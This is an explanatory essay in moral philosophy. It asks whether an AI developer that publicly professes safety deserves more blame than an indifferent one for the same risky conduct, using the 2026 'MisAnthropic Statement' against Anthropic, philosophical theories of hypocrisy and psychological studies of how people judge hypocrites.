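# Does professing safety make an AI developer more culpable when it falls short?

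## The charge of hypocrisy and the comparison it calls for

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence tell the public that the technology could be catastrophic and that they are taking special care with it. Critics reply that some of these companies run much the same risks as the rest of the industry, and call them hypocrites. This accusation raises a question in moral philosophy. If two agents do the same bad thing, and only one had claimed to care about avoiding it, does that one deserve more blame, or do its words just make the fault easier to point out? Here, *profession* means any public statement, from a slogan to a detailed policy, in which a developer presents itself as committed to safety.

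Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, is a prominent target of the accusation. Seven former employees of its rival OpenAI founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees cited in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, spoke at the exchange about its "safety-first" culture. The company warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

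On 18 November, the day before those shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges (a change of policy in February 2026 is the main example) and lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject what they describe as a reckless attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good. The statement does not use the word "hypocrisy", but warning everyone about something and then doing it is roughly what people mean by the word.

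The organiser was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), that it led the effort, but the Center wrote only that it had joined the coalition in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, 2026), and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and several moral philosophers, among them R. Jay Wallace, a leading theorist of blame. A few signatories have founded AI companies themselves, which may affect whether they are entitled to blame Anthropic.

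The signatories are an odd alliance of people such as Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, the accelerationist movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. A signatory who holds that view can hardly be objecting to the speed, so the complaint must be about the branding, the lobbying, or the power that Anthropic might end up with. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, told Constantin that concern about that power unites the coalition, whose members disagree on almost everything else.

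Anthropic defends itself mainly by pointing to what it does. A spokesperson told Nolan, for an article of 28 November, that the company had set out to create a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety, and that it remains true to its vision. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the same strategy by saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by the People's Republic of China, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). Amodei spoke a month before the statement, and the spokesperson's remarks, as Nolan quotes them, were general, so neither addressed the charges one by one.

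The wording of the statement's short preface matters more than the wording of its charges. The signatories write there that "Anthropic and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They add that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation commercially and politically. They thus concede that the rivals are in the same race, and they single out Anthropic because it professes safety.

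That premise could support different conclusions. One person might think that professing safety makes Anthropic worse than a rival that does the same thing. Another might think Anthropic no guiltier than the rest, but single it out because investors were about to give it more than $81 billion, partly on the strength of its reputation, and needed to hear the other side. A third might choose Anthropic because its published warnings make it the easiest developer to build a case against. The signatories do not say which of these they mean, and the thousand of them probably don't all agree.

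One signatory who has spelled out some reasons is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). Soares argues that Anthropic does not behave sensibly given the worldview its own leaders express, an argument that depends on what the company professes. He also argues that whoever takes on the job of building superintelligence takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make building it look necessary. This second argument applies even to a developer that has never mentioned safety, because the responsibility comes from building. The two arguments are easy to confuse when the same company both professes safety and is trying to build superintelligence.

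### Two developers

Imagine two companies. Each trains the same model, runs the same tests, gets the same worrying result from one of them, and releases the model on the same day with the same safeguards. Suppose each release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a great many people. The *professing developer* has said for years that safety comes first. The *indifferent developer* says, when anyone asks, that it does not care, and that if society wants more precautions then society can pay for them. Is the professing developer more, less or equally to blame for the risk?

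Intuitions about the two developers conflict. The one that professes safety seems worse because it adds pretence to the danger, but the indifferent one also seems worse, because it shows open contempt for the people it endangers, while the other at least admits that they matter. Anyone who considers the case from those people's side may wonder why pretence or contempt should count, given that the odds of dying are the same.

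Real companies do not come in such pairs, so the comparison has to stipulate that their conduct is the same. A developer that professes safety may also be safer than its rivals. People who care about safety go to work there (most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, Nolan writes), and the company may feel bound by what it has said. It may just as well be more dangerous. A reputation for care can attract money and talent that speed up the work, and people convinced of their own good intentions may allow themselves risks they would not trust anyone else with.

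Amodei's examples of restraint fit the first picture of Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave the second when he told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying in September that slowing down for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Less than two months later, a group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026). If the report is right, this conduct counts against Anthropic whatever Amodei had said, and it would also count against a company that had said nothing about slowing down.

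Anyone who blames Anthropic more or less than a rival may be responding to a difference in what the companies do. Roughly, the gap in blame between two real companies is the sum of what their conduct and their words contribute, and we can't work out either share from the size of the gap. Suppose the company that professes safety makes a release with a one-in-two-thousand chance of disaster, an indifferent company makes one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a critic blames them equally. The critic may think that neither the words nor the lower risk makes any difference, or may give credit for the lower risk and take away exactly that much for the hypocrisy. We can't tell which from the verdict alone. If the risks were equal, a difference in blame would have to come from professing safety or from something that goes along with it.

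The crude sum assumes that blame simply adds up, and it may not. A profession of safety might matter only when there is a failing for it to make worse. A developer that lives up to its words has given nobody anything to blame on this score. Both of the imagined companies therefore fall short, and by the same amount. Making them equal in this way also avoids confusing two standards. As the blogger Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. Defenders tend to compare Anthropic with its rivals, while critics tend to compare it with what the danger requires. The two imagined companies are equal by both standards.

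Professing safety is itself something a company does. If investors put in money because of it, the professing developer has done something to them that the indifferent developer has not, so "the same conduct" can only mean the same building, testing and releasing. The comparison also leaves open what either company privately believes or cares about. The professing developer might be sincere but weak, or it might be insincere, and the indifferent developer might care more than it admits. Much of the disagreement about the case may well come from people making different assumptions on these points without noticing.

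### Four questions in one charge

"Hypocrite" is a compact word, and people who use it against a company may be answering any of four questions.

The most basic question is whether the act was *wrong*, meaning that it breached a duty, whatever the agent knew or meant. A nurse might give a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle. The patient had a claim to the right drug and did not get it. The hospital ought to acknowledge that, even though nobody would want to punish the nurse. For the two developers, the question is whether releasing the model breached a duty to the people it endangered. If the duty is simply not to impose a risk of that size, both breached it. The professing developer might have breached a further duty as well, if its words amounted to a promise or a deception.

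*Blameworthiness*, or culpability, is how much blame an agent deserves for an act, given what it knew, intended and cared about. Suppose two drivers pass a school at twice the speed limit. One has a speedometer that failed that morning without any sign of it, while the other sees how fast he is going and doesn't care. Both break the same rule by the same margin, but the second driver is much more to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), philosophers broadly agree that lack of control excuses an agent, as does ignorance that is not the agent's own fault. Some philosophers separate blame from wrongness further. T. M. Scanlon holds that blame responds to what an action means for the relations between people, and that judging the action wrong is no part of blame. On such a view, two developers could do equally impermissible things and still deserve different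 responses, because their actions showed different attitudes to other people.

Hypocrisy also affects *standing*, the entitlement to blame someone. If a colleague who is late every morning tells you off for being late today, the criticism is accurate, but "look who's talking" seems a fair reply. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that someone who replies this way is not denying that the criticism is sound, only the critic's right to make it. Much of the philosophical writing on hypocrisy is about the hypocrite as a critic of others, and it is easy to apply it by mistake to the question of how much blame an AI developer deserves for its own conduct. A developer that professes safety and cuts corners may lose its standing to lecture other companies about safety, but it does not follow that it is more to blame for cutting corners.

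The fourth question is about *proof*, or how easily others can show the fault. Suppose two landlords each skip the yearly boiler inspection. One keeps a maintenance log in which this year's box is empty, and the other keeps no records. A tenant can quickly establish the first landlord's neglect but may never establish the second's, though both neglected the same thing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people need adequate evidence to blame someone appropriately, even if that person is guilty. Evidence about other people's minds is the hardest to get. Gideon Rosen thinks minds are so opaque, and the conditions for culpable ignorance so strict, that we are almost never entitled to much confidence that someone is to blame. Even if the difficulty is less severe than Rosen thinks, a profession of safety can reduce it, because a developer that has published warnings about a danger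 has supplied the evidence that it knew about it.

A developer that professes safety also attracts closer inspection. Anthropic warned prospective investors in its filing that its safety stance might expose it to "heightened scrutiny" and political backlash, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Suppose that a developer that professes safety and one that is indifferent to it have ten faults each, and that the press, former staff and regulators find eight of the first developer's faults and three of the second's. The public record will make the first developer look nearly three times as bad. That gap comes entirely from closer inspection, but a reader who forgets this will mistake it for a difference in blameworthiness.

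The MisAnthropic Statement touches on all four of these in three sentences. The word "reckless" concerns blameworthiness, since it ordinarily means knowingly taking a risk. The complaints about weakened pledges and about courting investors with safety branding each suggest a separate wrong. The opening line, that Anthropic warns of a danger and races towards it, serves as proof, since the signatories need not convince Anthropic of a danger it has already announced. It could also bear on blameworthiness, if the warnings show knowledge that a silent rival lacks. The closing "we must reject" raises the question of who "we" are. Someone could accept all of the statement's factual claims and still be undecided on whether Anthropic is more to blame than a competitor that does the same and says nothing.

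### Blaming a company

Talk of what a company knew and cared about may look like a figure of speech. When we say that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, we mean only that it caused the damage. Perhaps a company is to blame in the same sense, and the real blame belongs to its managers.

The usual tests suggest that a company can be blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that an agent can be blamed only if it can reflect, reason about what to do, decide, and act on the decision. A company, unlike a hurricane, has arrangements for all of this: staff who gather information, committees that weigh it, a board that decides, and rules for revising the decision when something goes wrong. The resulting decision need not match what any of the people involved thinks. Suppose a company releases a model only if its tests are reliable *and* its safeguards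 hold. Of its three directors, the first believes both, the second trusts only the tests, and the third trusts only the safeguards. The board votes on the two points separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the company releases the model, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the discursive dilemma. If the release is a disaster, each director can truthfully report having voted as the evidence seemed to point. Part of the fault lies in the decision procedure, which the company itself adopted and kept.

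How well blame fits a company depends on what blame is. For Scanlon, blaming someone means judging that they have damaged a relationship and revising one's own attitudes and intentions accordingly. People often do this to companies. Customers leave and employees resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. For Antony Duff, the aim of blame is to get the wrongdoer to recognise its guilt and repent. A company can admit fault, compensate people and change its rules, but it is debatable whether that amounts to repentance. Wallace, the signatory, holds that blaming means feeling something like resentment or indignation. Many people feel that towards companies, but companies cannot feel guilt, and a critic who thinks a proper target of resentment must be able to feel it will want to direct the resentment at the executives instead.

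To compare the two developers, we need only accept that a company can deserve blame for which considerations its established procedures take into account and which they ignore. Its managers can also deserve blame for their own part. A chief executive who writes a false safety pledge is personally answerable for it whether or not the company is.

### Degrees of profession

The indifferent developer is mostly a hypothetical, useful for reasoning but hard to find. Hardly any company wants to tell customers and regulators that it does not care whether its product kills people. Most companies that build the most capable models have published some kind of safety framework, in which they state which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a danger threshold.

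The leaders of AI developers also profess a commitment to safety in less formal ways. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed and promised to match one of its proposals, which was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Grech recounts the exchange in *Dario Is Right* (2026), and adds that Musk had signed a call for a pause in 2023 and that neither he nor Altman defended the idea when President Trump attacked it two days later.

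This makes the word "uniquely" in the MisAnthropic Statement hard to accept without qualification. It is false if it means that only Anthropic claims to care about safety, but there is a good case that Anthropic has made safety part of its identity more than any rival has. Stan, in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026), judged that no company in the industry had done more to warn the public about the technology it is building, and few others could describe their founding as a walkout over safety.

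In practice, the comparison is between companies that profess more and companies that profess less, and there is no single scale for "more". A three-word post can reach millions of readers while committing its author to very little. A framework with numbered thresholds may have only a few hundred readers, but they can check it line by line against what the company does. A warning that AI might end humanity is a claim about the world, and it leaves open what the speaker will do about it. Even if professing safety does add to blame when all else is equal, it would be a mistake to rank actual companies' blame by how much they talk about safety.

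## What hypocrisy is, and which failures are not hypocrisy

Philosophers define hypocrisy in several ways, and a developer can be a hypocrite on one definition but not on another. All the definitions start from a mismatch between what someone professes and what that person does or is. Most philosophers agree that this mismatch alone is not enough for hypocrisy. Someone who praises a diet for weeks and then eats half a cake has been inconsistent, but "hypocrite" seems too strong. Philosophers disagree about what else hypocrisy requires.

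### What turns a mismatch into hypocrisy

On one old view, hypocrisy is pretence. The word comes from the Greek for acting a part, and according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a long tradition takes hypocrites to be people who advocate principles they do not hold, in order to mislead or manipulate others. Molière's Tartuffe, who feigns piety to raise his standing and seduce his benefactor's wife, fits this view. But it doesn't cover the biblical King David, who sleeps with Bathsheba and brings about her husband's death. When the prophet Nathan tells him of a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, David is furious with the rich man, and Nathan answers, "You are the man." David looks like a hypocrite, yet his anger is real and he is not trying to fool anyone. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) also argues that nearly everyone tries to look a bit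 better than they are, so pretence alone can't explain why people find hypocrisy so offensive.

David fits a rival tradition better, on which hypocrites make exceptions of themselves. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller define someone as hypocritical about a norm if they are to blame for breaking it and are disposed to blame others, but not themselves, for breaking it, with no good reason for the difference. This definition does not cover Tartuffe. Rossi (2018), in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, points out that Tartuffe cares nothing for religious rules, so he only pretends to blame people who break them. Nor does it cover a lecherous priest who preaches chastity as kindly advice, because he blames nobody. This gap matters for AI developers because a company can profess safety without blaming anyone.

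Bloomfield (2018), in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, argues that hypocrisy involves a double standard but need not involve blaming anyone. Hypocrites try to take a wrongful advantage by following one standard in private and another in public, or by applying different standards to cases of the same type. A politician who fakes religious faith to win votes is a hypocrite. Jews who feigned Christian belief under the Spanish Inquisition were not, because the advantage they took was not wrongful. Bloomfield also requires that the benefit go to the hypocrite, which seems too narrow. Rossi (2021), in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, describes a mother who thinks an accuser's credible testimony is enough to establish a sexual offence, but demands corroboration when someone accuses her own son. She still looks like a hypocrite, even though she does this for her son's benefit.

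Rossi has offered two definitions. On the commitment account of 2018, someone is hypocritical about a norm, good or ideal if three things hold:

- they are responsible for failing to respond to it appropriately;
- without good reason, they are not disposed to accept blame from others for the failure;
- they are disposed to communicate commitment to it.

The case of Ted Haggard, an American evangelical pastor who preached against homosexuality while secretly having sex with a man, supports Rossi's definition. Suppose Haggard believed what he preached and felt terrible guilt. Fritz and Miller's definition would leave him out because he blamed himself, but he would still be a hypocrite on Rossi's because he hid what he did to escape other people's blame. Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* describes a case that is a problem for Rossi's definition. Ann resents thieves but steals openly, and she always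 finds that her own circumstances excuse her. She tolerates other people's resentment because she thinks they lack her moral insight. Rossi's definition doesn't count her as a hypocrite, since Rossi uses "accept" blame to mean tolerate it.

Rossi's later definition says that hypocritical behaviour is a pair of actions or attitudes that are inconsistent with each other and express what a person values or claims to value. The pair must also reflect badly on the person by showing pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality, or attitudes typical of these vices. In all four, the person represents himself as better than he is. Tartuffe is pretentious and Ann is self-righteous, so both now count as hypocrites. Franck, a Jew with forged papers under Nazi occupation, repeats Nazi slogans to avoid suspicion. Eva Feder Kittay considers him a hypocrite who has done nothing wrong. Rossi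 has to deny that he is a hypocrite, which seems right if hypocrisy is by definition objectionable.

Isserow and Klein's account depends less on a person's psychology. For them, hypocrites are people who have undermined their claim to moral authority through a mismatch, typically between their judgments and their actions. Moral authority is the standing that leads others to seek someone's guidance and take their criticism seriously. An animal-rights campaigner who secretly eats bacon loses it, whatever the motive. The account also explains why a charge of hypocrisy tends to spread to other conduct. People may call a vegan who preaches the environmental benefits of the diet a hypocrite for avoiding public transport. Shea's counterexample is Dave, who lies to his girlfriend and resents her for lying to him. When she complains, he explains that nobody should lie to a coolheaded person like himself,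 whereas she is oversensitive. Dave has never broken the rule he advertises, so it is hard to say which professed standard he has undermined.

Shea's own account covers Dave. Shea defines the vice of hypocrisy as sparing oneself, but not others, the pain of receiving blame that one believes is deserved. Dave does this by never letting himself believe that he is at fault. Other people know they are at fault and hide it, like a woman who condemned her ex-husband's infidelity and now conceals her own affair. The account is less intuitive in some cases. Most people would call a gay politician a prize hypocrite if he saw nothing wrong with homosexuality but attacked an openly gay rival to win votes. Shea says that the politician is a hypocrite only in a thin, everyday sense, and that his real offence is to deceive the public and expose his rival to a punishment he himself thinks unjust.

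### Failures that resemble hypocrisy

*Lying.* Hypocrisy doesn't require lying. A father who secretly smokes and warns his children never to start isn't lying, because the warning is true and he believes it. Isserow and Klein think his children could still rightly call him a hypocrite if they found his cigarettes, even though he acted out of concern for them. If he smoked in front of them and said "do as I say, not as I do", the charge would lose much of its force, since he would no longer be posing as an example. But it might keep some. In a study by Mark Alicke, Ellen Gordon and David Rose that Bloomfield cites, 57 percent of participants judged parents hypocritical for warning their children off drugs that the parents admitted having taken. Lying without hypocrisy is common too, as when someone praises a friend's terrible haircut.

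*Weakness of will* means acting against one's own better judgment. Rossi imagines a different Haggard, who gives in once, tells his congregation, resigns and stops condemning other people. This Haggard has broken his own rule but is not a hypocrite. Ordinary speakers are less forgiving. In the study by Alicke, Gordon and Rose, 83.2 percent judged a priest hypocritical for a single affair that he was too weak to resist, and 91.8 percent did so if he had repeated affairs.

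*Self-deception* is compatible with hypocrisy, and is often how people manage to be hypocrites. The same researchers described Ronald, a student who parties far more than he studies and criticises others for slacking. When Ronald knew he was a poor student, 90 percent of participants thought him hypocritical, and when he sincerely believed he was studying as hard as he could, 74.3 percent still did. A patient who persuades himself that a lump is nothing to worry about also deceives himself, but he isn't a hypocrite, because he isn't presenting himself as better than he is.

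An *honest change of mind* is not hypocrisy, even when the timing is suspicious. Rossi imagines Polly, a geology graduate who says it would be deeply immoral to work for an oil company, and then hears that the starting salary is $500,000. A few weeks later she has taken the job and tells her friend that the science is murkier than she had thought. Her friend can't tell from this explanation whether she is a hypocrite. The salary may only have prompted her to read more, and the reading changed her mind, which would not be hypocrisy. But if she read selectively because she wanted the money, and tells herself that she weighed the evidence fairly, she is a hypocrite.

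*Holding an ideal one has not reached* is not in itself hypocrisy. If a city adopts the goal of having no road deaths and six people die on its roads the next year, nobody should call it hypocritical if it published the figure and is rebuilding its worst junctions. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, argue that organisations often have to talk about a goal before they know how to reach it, and that the talk can help to bring about the action. A critic who compares words and deeds on a single day will miss this. The defence works only for statements presented as goals. It covers a developer that says "we aim to test every model for eight weeks" and falls short, but not one that says "we test every model for eight weeks".

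*Culpable ignorance* is not hypocrisy either. In Rossi's example, Foolish Fritz condemns anyone who gambles with the family's money, then sends $25,000 to a supposed prince who emailed him asking for a loan. Fritz is inconsistent and at fault, but his fault is gullibility. Similarly, a developer that botches its safety tests through incompetence and releases a dangerous model may be badly to blame, but it would not be a hypocrite.

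### Three versions of the professing developer

Suppose the professing developer has pledged to test every model for eight weeks but releases one after three weeks. This could have happened in at least three ways. The *insincere* developer wrote the pledge to please customers and never meant to keep it. The *yielding* developer meant to keep it but gave in when a rival announced a launch date. The *revising* developer decided that waiting achieved little once rivals had released similar models. It published a new rule with its reasons before the release, and it would accept the same reasoning from a rival.

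| What makes a mismatch hypocrisy | Insincere | Yielding | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretence | Yes | Only if it hides the lapse | No |
| Blaming others but not oneself | No, since any blame is feigned | Only if it blames rivals for the same thing and excuses itself | No |
| Double standard for wrongful advantage | Yes | If it goes on profiting from the pledge | No |
| Professed commitment without accepting blame | Yes, if it deflects blame | If it deflects blame | No |
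| Inconsistency that shows one of four vices | Yes | If it is complacent, for example | Only if it reasoned in bad faith |
| Undermined moral authority | Yes | Yes | No, if it reconsidered with care |
| Avoiding blame one believes deserved | No | Only if it blames rivals and spares itself | No |

The insincere developer is not a hypocrite on two of the seven definitions, though many people would consider it the worst of the three. It never thought the pledge mattered, so it cannot be trying to escape blame it thinks it deserves. People who hold those definitions can still judge it just as harshly. Shea would presumably say its offence is deceit, as she says of the politician.

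Whether the yielding developer is a hypocrite depends largely on what it does next. If it announces that it broke its own rule and accepts the criticism, it resembles the Haggard who resigned, and only Isserow and Klein's definition clearly still applies. Even they allow that a lapse may sometimes diminish a claim to authority without destroying it. If the developer keeps advertising eight weeks of testing, it is a hypocrite on most of the definitions. If it also attacks a rival for testing for only three weeks, it is a hypocrite on all of them.

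More subtly, the yielding developer may start to reason like Dave, saying that racing is reckless when other companies do it but sensible in its own case because it is the careful one. This may even be true, since some differences between companies do matter. Shea suggests a way to tell. If his girlfriend's lies came to satisfy whatever excuse Dave gives, he would find another. So we can ask whether the developer would accept its own excuse from an equally careful rival, or would find a new reason why that rival should stop.

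The revising developer is the hardest to judge from outside, for the same reason as Polly. A company whose circumstances have changed often has a commercial interest in concluding that its old rule no longer makes sense, and the conclusion can still be correct. Openness about the change helps outsiders judge it, though it doesn't settle the matter, so it is significant that the MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of having weakened its pledges *quietly*. If the revision was open and in good faith, the charge of hypocrisy fails on every definition in the table, although people who relied on the old pledges might still have a complaint.

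The indifferent developer is not a hypocrite on any of them. Isserow and Klein note that egoists who openly say they don't take morality seriously are surely not hypocrites.

### How sincere people can make a hypocritical organisation

All three versions treat the developer as if it had one mind, which either means its words or doesn't. But a company can break its word even when nobody in it has lied or changed their mind. Suppose that a safety team writes the eight-week pledge and means it. A sales team that has barely read the pledge then promises a customer delivery six weeks after training ends. The release committee can't keep both promises, and it chooses to keep the one to the customer.

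The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson explains in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) that organisations depend on the support of groups that want incompatible things. They can satisfy more of these groups by talking to suit one, deciding to suit another and acting to suit a third. In one Swedish city he studied, voters wanted many large investments, but there was money for only one. Before an election, the leading politicians drew up a list of 44 projects with a new school at the top, and they campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The budget that followed contained four projects, and the only one the city carried out in the following year was a new town hall.

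The politicians in that story may well have been hypocrites in the ordinary sense. But Brunsson stresses that an organisation can produce such inconsistencies even when none of its members is inconsistent, if different departments handle talk and action with some independence from each other. Brunsson calls this separation "decoupling". A political unit can air every opinion and pass decisions, while an administrative unit does what is practicable. Organisations can also separate talk from action over time, or by audience. An AI company could do the same, with one message for regulators and another for customers who want the new model soon.

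Christensen and colleagues report that Brunsson later went further and argued that talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. Setting up a council for gender equality, for example, can reassure everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, which lets the organisation put off acting on it. If AI safety works like this, a generously funded safety team might make it easier for a company to race. Christensen and colleagues think this is too pessimistic as a general rule, because talk can also commit an organisation and push it towards action later. Both effects seem possible, and a company's history is probably a better guide than either theory. If its pledges have tended to change its behaviour within a year or two, the pessimistic reading looks weak.

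Brunsson treats organised hypocrisy as normal and often useful to the organisation, so finding it in a company does not by itself show a moral failing. To show one, a critic has to look at how the company deals with the gap between what it says and what it does. Suppose the safety team reports that the sales team is signing contracts that the company's safety pledge forbids. If managers respond by giving the safety team a veto over such contracts, the breach looks more like a mistake. If they change nothing because the pledge brings in customers and the contracts bring in money, the company is knowingly profiting from the gap, even if the people who wrote the pledge were sincere.

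Some of these definitions are easier to apply to companies than others. Under Isserow and Klein's definition, calling a company hypocritical means, first of all, that nobody should take its moral pronouncements seriously, which makes sense whether or not companies have feelings. Shea's definition requires the company to believe, or to avoid believing, that it deserves blame, and it is unclear whose belief would count if the safety team and the release committee disagreed.

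### From inconsistency to blame

A critic who shows that a company's release dates don't match its pledge hasn't shown why. The company might be insincere, weak, complacent, badly organised or honestly persuaded that the old rule was mistaken. Some of these are much worse than others, and some may not be failings at all. Even among hypocrites, blame varies. Tartuffe and the smoking father can both be called hypocrites, but hardly anyone would blame them equally. Rossi makes this point in defence of the commitment account, arguing that putting weak-willed and calculating hypocrites in one category does not make them morally equivalent, and that many of the weak-willed ones may not be objectionable at all.

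In the later paper, Rossi also distinguishes conduct that reflects badly on someone from conduct that makes them blameworthy, meaning that others may fairly sanction them for it. Sanctions seem fair only if the person had enough control to avoid them. If a developer breaks a pledge, that might show complacency and reasonably lower people's opinion of the developer, before anyone has worked out whether it could have kept the pledge.

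## Deception, undeserved credit and betrayed trust

The simplest argument for blaming the professing developer more is that its words are a separate offence. Both developers endanger people by releasing the model, but the professing developer has also misled people about how careful it is, won credit it doesn't deserve, and betrayed those who trusted it. The indifferent developer is guilty only of the endangerment, so it has less to answer for.

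Each part of this argument can fail while the others hold. A company can mislead people without earning any credit for it, and it can mislead someone who never trusted it. Even if every part is true, the developer that professes safety may have committed more wrongs than an indifferent one without being more to blame for the release itself. Similarly, a drunk driver who has also cheated on his taxes has done two bad things, but the tax fraud doesn't make his driving any worse.

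### Does a profession of safety mislead anyone?

When a developer calls racing reckless, people tend to conclude that it isn't racing, even if it hasn't said so, judging by five studies in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017). In the first, 619 people read stories about possible misconduct, such as doping on a track team or cheating in a take-home chemistry exam. Sometimes the main character condemned the misconduct, and sometimes somebody else did. Participants thought better of characters who condemned it, but only when they weren't told how those characters behaved. In the second study, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

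The third study, with 451 participants, compared hypocrites with liars and with people who said nothing. In one story, Becky's friend mentions that someone they know downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, Becky calls this morally wrong, or says she doesn't do it, or the story gives no reply. She then downloads music illegally. On a sliding scale where higher scores were better, silent wrongdoers averaged 44.8, liars 36.2 and hypocrites 32.1.

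Psychologists often express such gaps as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. On this measure, the gap between liars and hypocrites was small (0.26), while the gap between silent wrongdoers and hypocrites was large (about 0.8). In a later replication with 338 participants, hypocrites were again rated clearly worse than silent wrongdoers but hardly worse than liars (a gap of 0.08), although the sample was too small to reliably detect the original gap between liars and hypocrites. So it is fairly safe to say that people in these experiments rated hypocrites below silent wrongdoers, but less safe to say that they rated hypocrites below liars.

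The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth, characters condemned something they did themselves and then confessed to an unrelated but equally serious fault, and participants did not forgive them. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people resent hypocrites for sending a *false signal*. Hypocrites lead others to think that they behave well by condemning misconduct, and only admitting to the same misconduct corrects that impression.

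If this theory is right, the professing developer's culpability depends on which version of it we have in mind. The insincere developer misleads people from the day it publishes its pledge. The yielding developer starts to mislead them when it cuts its tests short and leaves the pledge on its website. The revising developer misleads only people who missed its announcement, and whether that is its fault depends on how hard it tried to reach them.

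Another story in the third study was about a man who ignores his mother's phone calls, which is very different from endangering the public. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* describes two experiments with 962 participants that tested a slightly closer case. Participants blamed someone more for the same environmental damage if that person had spoken up for climate protection than if they had said nothing. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side.

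### A model of why people punish false words

People sometimes object to hypocrisy even when they object to neither the words nor the deed. Someone who eats meat and admires vegans may still resent a vegan campaigner who secretly eats steak. In *The function of hypocrisy norms*, Schaefer and Jeffers (2025) explain this with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

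Imagine a vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job. A share *p* of the applicants are real vegans, and the rest eat meat. Hiring a real vegan is worth 1 to the organisation, hiring a meat-eater is worth 0, and hiring nobody is worth *a*, which is between 0 and 1. Every applicant values the job at 1 and a rejection at 0.

If applicants can lie without penalty, they can all claim to be vegan. The organisation then learns nothing from the claim, so it should hire only if *p* is greater than *a*. If *p* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.5, it hires nobody, and the real vegans miss out on a job that suits them because anyone can imitate them.

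Now suppose people punish hypocrites, so that a false claim carries an expected penalty of *c*. A meat-eater who lies his way into the job ends up with 1 − *c*, and one who tells the truth gets 0. If *c* is more than 1, meat-eaters do better by telling the truth, so only real vegans claim to be vegan and the organisation can safely believe them. If *c* is less than 1, meat-eaters who expect to get the job will go on lying, and the organisation again has to guess who is vegan.

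Most leading AI developers say that they care about safety, much like the version of the game where talk carries no penalty. If a developer risks nothing by saying this, a wary investor learns nothing from it but isn't misled either. False professions mislead people who take them at face value. They also prevent wary listeners from using developers' statements to identify the careful ones, and they make it harder for careful developers to stand out.

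This is a good reason to have a custom of blaming hypocrites, but the amount of blame that deters hypocrisy may not be the amount a hypocrite deserves. The expected cost *c* depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the punishment, so deterrence takes a harsher punishment when fewer hypocrites are caught, even though an applicant who lied is no guiltier. If only one hypocrite in ten gets caught, the punishment has to outweigh the value of ten jobs. If nine in ten get caught, a punishment slightly worse than losing one job is enough.

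Schaefer and Jeffers don't claim to have shown what hypocrites deserve. Schaefer told the University at Buffalo (2025) that knowing what such blame is for can help people see when someone is misusing it politically. They also allow that an accusation made in bad faith can still deter others from false signalling. For example, if a rival called a developer that professes safety a hypocrite purely to take its customers, the accusation could still discourage other developers from professing safety falsely.

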